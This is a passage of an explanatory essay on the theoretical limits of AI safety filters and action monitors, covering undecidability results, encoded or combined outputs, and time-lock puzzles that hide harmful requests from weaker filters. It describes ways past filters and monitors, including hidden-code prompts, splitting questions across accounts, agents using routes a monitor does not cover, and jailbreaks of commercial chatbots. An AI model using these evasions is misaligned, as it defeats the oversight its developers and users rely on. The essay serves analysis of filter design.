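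A filter could also avoid the halting problem by requiring the generator to supply a proof of safety with each program, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Programmers have proved important properties of individual programs, including a whole operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Such a filter would be sound if the proofs covered the right property, but it would reject safe programs that came without a proof.

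### Monitors that watch actions

A filter has to predict a program's actions from its text. A monitor watches the program while it runs, checks each action just before it happens, and can stop the program. Amer and colleagues show that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions break the rule. This is trivial when the rule is a list of forbidden actions. For example, a monitor for file deletion can stop the program just before it deletes a file, without having to determine in advance whether the calculation before that point will end.

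The rule can also refer to what happened earlier. A company might allow an AI agent to read confidential files and to send messages outside the company, but not to send such a message after reading such a file. The monitor only has to record whether the agent has opened a confidential file. The monitor can't enforce a duty to do something eventually, such as deleting the confidential data after the work is finished. However long the agent delays, it might still delete the data later, so the monitor can never detect a violation.

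This guarantee holds only if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can observe every action and stop each harmful one in time. If an agent finds a route the monitor doesn't cover, the guarantee doesn't apply, just as Anthropic's classifiers gave no protection in the unfiltered contractor conversations.

The monitor also loses its advantage when the harmful action is delivering a text. Sending an email is an ordinary action, and whether it is harmful depends on the email's contents. The monitor has to judge the text before the agent sends it, which brings back the original problem. If the email contains a program, a second monitor on the computer that runs it can stop the program's forbidden actions, but nobody can put such a monitor on a human reader.

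Amer and colleagues prefer checking each action just before it leaves the system to judging an agent's written requests beforehand. That seems right for an agent that moves money or changes files, where developers can list many of the dangerous actions. It is much less useful for a chatbot that answers chemistry questions, because the person who reads the answer takes any harmful action later, outside the system.

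### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

The theorem is about how many strings a filter gets wrong, not how often those strings occur. Infinitely many strings can have a tiny total probability. For example, a filter that was wrong only about outputs longer than a million pages could make infinitely many errors without affecting anyone.

Amer and colleagues show that the theorem sets no positive lower limit on average error. For any fixed distribution of outputs, some finite set of outputs makes up more than 99.9999% of what the generator writes. For any rule, decidable or not, a filter that passes only the permitted outputs in that set never passes a forbidden output and wrongly blocks fewer than one output in a million.

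Building such a filter requires someone to know the right verdict for every output in the collection. If the rule is undecidable, no single algorithm can build such a filter from every possible collection. The low rate of false alarms also depends on the distribution staying the same. If users start asking about something new, the filter may block nearly every answer, though it will remain sound.

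Those false alarms may do harm. Amer and colleagues give the examples of a research tool that withholds an idea needed to find a remedy and a security tool that blocks an unfamiliar method for recognising a weakness. Suppose a developer promises to block every forbidden output and pass every permitted output that somebody might urgently need. If any permitted output could be urgently needed, the filter must be exact, blocking every forbidden output and passing every permitted one. Nobody can keep that promise when the rule is undecidable and the generator can write anything.

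Several answers often serve the same need, so the developer may be able to make the weaker promise that at least one of them will pass the filter. Redwood's story filter relied on having several suitable answers in this way.

### What the recipient can decode or combine

So far the rule has been a fixed set of strings, so whether a text is forbidden doesn't depend on who reads it. But the same text can mean different things to different readers. For example, "The roses need watering" is an ordinary remark unless two people have agreed that it means "go ahead".

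Glukhov and colleagues turn this into a result that holds even for outputs of limited length. They assume that a text is as harmful as whatever its recipient can decode from it, that the generator can write its answers in any code the user describes, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user knows. Any harmless-looking string might then stand for a forbidden one, so a filter that must block every string that might carry a forbidden meaning has to block everything, unless the rule forbids nothing.

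This doesn't contradict the finding that an exact filter exists whenever outputs have a length limit. Amer and colleagues assume that the rule determines in advance whether each string is allowed, but here that depends on something in the recipient's mind. The filter doesn't have that information, and more computing power wouldn't supply it.

The assumption about codes is so demanding that it makes even a weather forecast suspect, because someone might have a code that gives it another meaning. In practice, the danger arises only if someone has asked the model to use a code and it has done so. A filter that checks the request and the reply together, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do, may have that request in its input. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strictest result doesn't cover such filters, though they expect other problems to remain.

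One of those problems is that people can combine permitted outputs into something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues mention a loophole Isaac Asimov described in his fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human. Several robots can together poison someone if each performs a step that looks innocent. A filter that checks each output separately can miss harm in the same way, especially if the outputs come from separate conversations.

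In principle, this affects any filter that leaves the generator more than one possible reply. A choice between two replies can answer a yes-or-no question, and twenty such answers can identify one of about a million possibilities. A developer could limit the system to a list of approved replies and check every sequence of them, but 1,000 replies already allow 10¹⁵ sequences of five.

The practical risk varies widely, because someone who combines harmless pieces has to know which ones to ask for and how to put them together. Glukhov and colleagues note that a model that gives out the letters of the alphabet hasn't revealed a secret, because anyone who could arrange them into the secret would already know it. The risk is greatest when a person understands the overall plan but lacks the skill to produce some of the parts.

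They conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, a field where people are used to managing risks they can't eliminate. They suggest controlling which users and documents can reach which tools and data, so that text from an untrusted source can't trigger a sensitive action. They also recommend monitoring users. Anthropic, for example, groups flagged conversations by customer, which could reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows. This would be less effective against several people who divided the questions among their accounts.

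### Filters that are faster than the model

Even when an exact filter exists, it may be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study this problem with tools from cryptography in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They first consider a filter that checks prompts before they reach the model. Its developers can train it by sending the model questions and observing the answers, but they can't see inside the model. The filter has to accept ordinary prompts and run much faster than the model.

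Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which locks a message so that opening it takes a known amount of calculation. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the standard version in 1996. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. The result, r^(2^t) mod n, is the key to the message.

With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, the successive remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the key is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. They calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, then divide 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4. The key is therefore 2⁴, or 16, which takes only two squarings to calculate. A real puzzle uses an n with hundreds of digits, so that nobody else can find its two factors. The maker then needs a few thousand multiplications, while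 the solver may need a billion squarings. As far as anyone knows, the solver can't save much time by using many computers at once, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside a prompt that looks ordinary. Any prompt reflects many arbitrary choices, such as which of two equally good words to use. In the proof, the puzzle determines those choices. To anyone who hasn't solved it, the puzzle looks like random numbers, so the prompt looks like any other. The model in the proof recovers the puzzle, solves it and answers the hidden request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell the harmful prompts from ordinary ones, so it accepts them almost as often.

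This argument depends on the gap in computing power, since a filter with as much time as the model could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues think such a gap is realistic because companies use small filters to save money and avoid delays. But the theorem applies only if the gap is large. If the model needs about t steps to solve the puzzle, the proof covers only filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the proof would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million. The theorem might not cover a filter that uses a hundredth of the model's computing power.

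Two variations do not need a gap but assume that the model and the malicious user cooperate. In one, they share a secret key. In the other, the model has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the model can decrypt. In both, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can detect the hidden requests, even if it is more powerful than the model.

### Outputs whose harm is hard to judge

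Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the model's answers. For any model whose answers vary enough, there is a second model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's ordinary ones. This holds even if the filter can run longer than the model.

The proof's measure of harm makes this possible. An output is harmful if solving a puzzle hidden inside it reveals something harmful, and solving the puzzle takes exponentially longer than writing the output did. Ball and colleagues compare this measure to the real world, where it eventually becomes clear whether a piece of advice was harmful. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. A reader might approve it and discover the discrimination only after the company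 has carried out the plan.

They accept that output filters are "trivial to construct" when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. This is a large concession, because experts can fairly easily recognise many of the outputs that developers worry about today. If a hidden request leads the model to write plain instructions for a weapon, a filter that reads the answer can still catch them. The theorem about prompts shows only that checking the prompt isn't enough.

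The result about outputs matters more for the systems that first interested Christiano and Redwood. A very capable AI might propose a plan whose consequences no person could work out in advance. The original argument's first premise was that a slow, trusted judge can recognise the harm, but with such a plan even the judge may have no faster method than carrying it out and seeing what happens.

### Contrived models and unproved assumptions

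The proof by Ball and colleagues uses language models that search prompts for hidden puzzles. Developers don't build such models, and the paper calls them "contrived and deliberately pathological". Ball and colleagues argue that an outside supplier of filters, who can't inspect the model, would need a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample refutes a general guarantee. They also point out that weaknesses that looked artificial have mattered before. In 2016, somebody exploited a supposedly theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network and stole over $60 million.

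This defence works against a guarantee that covers all models, but it is little help in predicting how often a good filter will fail on a particular model that nobody designed to defeat it. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore goes too far when it concludes that there will always be a way through any filter. The article does report evidence that a gap in ability between a filter and its model can matter in practice. Researchers inspired by the theory got forbidden information from several commercial chatbots with requests that the main model could understand but its filter could not.

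The theorems also depend on unproven assumptions. The proof in the 2025 paper uses puzzles based on the same kind of number as RSA encryption, and anyone who could factor that number quickly could open the puzzle at once. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's agents found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. A puzzle maker can respond by using a larger number.

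Concern about encryption has grown since then. Parekh (2026), in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the US National Security Agency urged organisations to upgrade their encryption immediately, after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses. Government agencies also said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Cryptographers have designed time-lock puzzles that don't depend on factoring and might resist quantum computers. If all time-lock puzzles failed, these proofs would fail too, but that wouldn't show that low-compute filters work.

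### Can judgement be separated from intelligence?

Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. They mean that developers can't make a powerful, untrusted model safe just by surrounding it with filters that decide what is harmful. The conference version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), has a more cautious title but still concludes that filtering needs access to the model's internal workings and about as much computing power as the model. It adds that spending on safety should match or exceed spending on capability.

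The proofs show that a filter much weaker than the model can't come with a guarantee that holds for every model. But they don't show that an equally powerful filter would be enough, and the result about outputs applies even to filters that run for longer than the model does. They also leave open whether a filter with access to the model's internal workings would succeed, which is one reason to be interested in probes that read the model's calculations. In the constructed example, the model already has the hidden content when it writes the puzzle, so a monitor that could read that content from the model's calculations wouldn't need to solve the puzzle.

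Ball and colleagues apply their argument to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check the actions of less trustworthy AI systems. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted system if the checker has to be just as intelligent. One possible reason is that the checker might be too slow or expensive to do all the work but still practical for checking the few decisions that look dangerous. A faster or cheaper system would then have to pick out those decisions, and it could miss dangerous ones that only the stronger checker would recognise.

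### Existence and cost

Amer and colleagues ask whether an exact filter exists, however slow, while Ball and colleagues ask whether a fast enough one exists. The answers can differ for the same rule. For example, the set of prompts that hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle is decidable, because a program can solve the puzzle and read the request. An exact filter for these prompts therefore exists, but under the cryptographic assumptions, no such filter can run much faster than the model.

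| What the rule forbids | Does an exact filter or monitor exist? | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Any phrase on a list | Yes | One pass through the text |
| False statements of arithmetic, any length | No | Not applicable |
| False statements of arithmetic, up to a fixed length | Yes | Unknown, and no single method builds the filter for every length |
| Programs that ever take a listed action | No | Not applicable |
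| Programs with a known time limit that take a listed action | Yes | Up to the cost of running the program |
| A listed action, checked as it is about to happen | Yes, if the monitor sees and can stop every action | One check per action |
| Prompts that hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle | Yes | About as much as solving the puzzle |

Redwood's rule against injuries isn't in the table because it never became a fixed set of strings. Once somebody had decided about the vampires and the other doubtful cases, an exact filter would certainly exist, since each passage was only a few sentences long. Neither theorem gives any reason to think the filter would need much computation, because an ordinary reader can usually recognise an injury in seconds. But the proof that the filter exists gives no practical way to find it. Redwood had to search by training classifiers on examples, and its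 final classifier accepted the exploding eyes because that search failed, not because a theorem made the error unavoidable.
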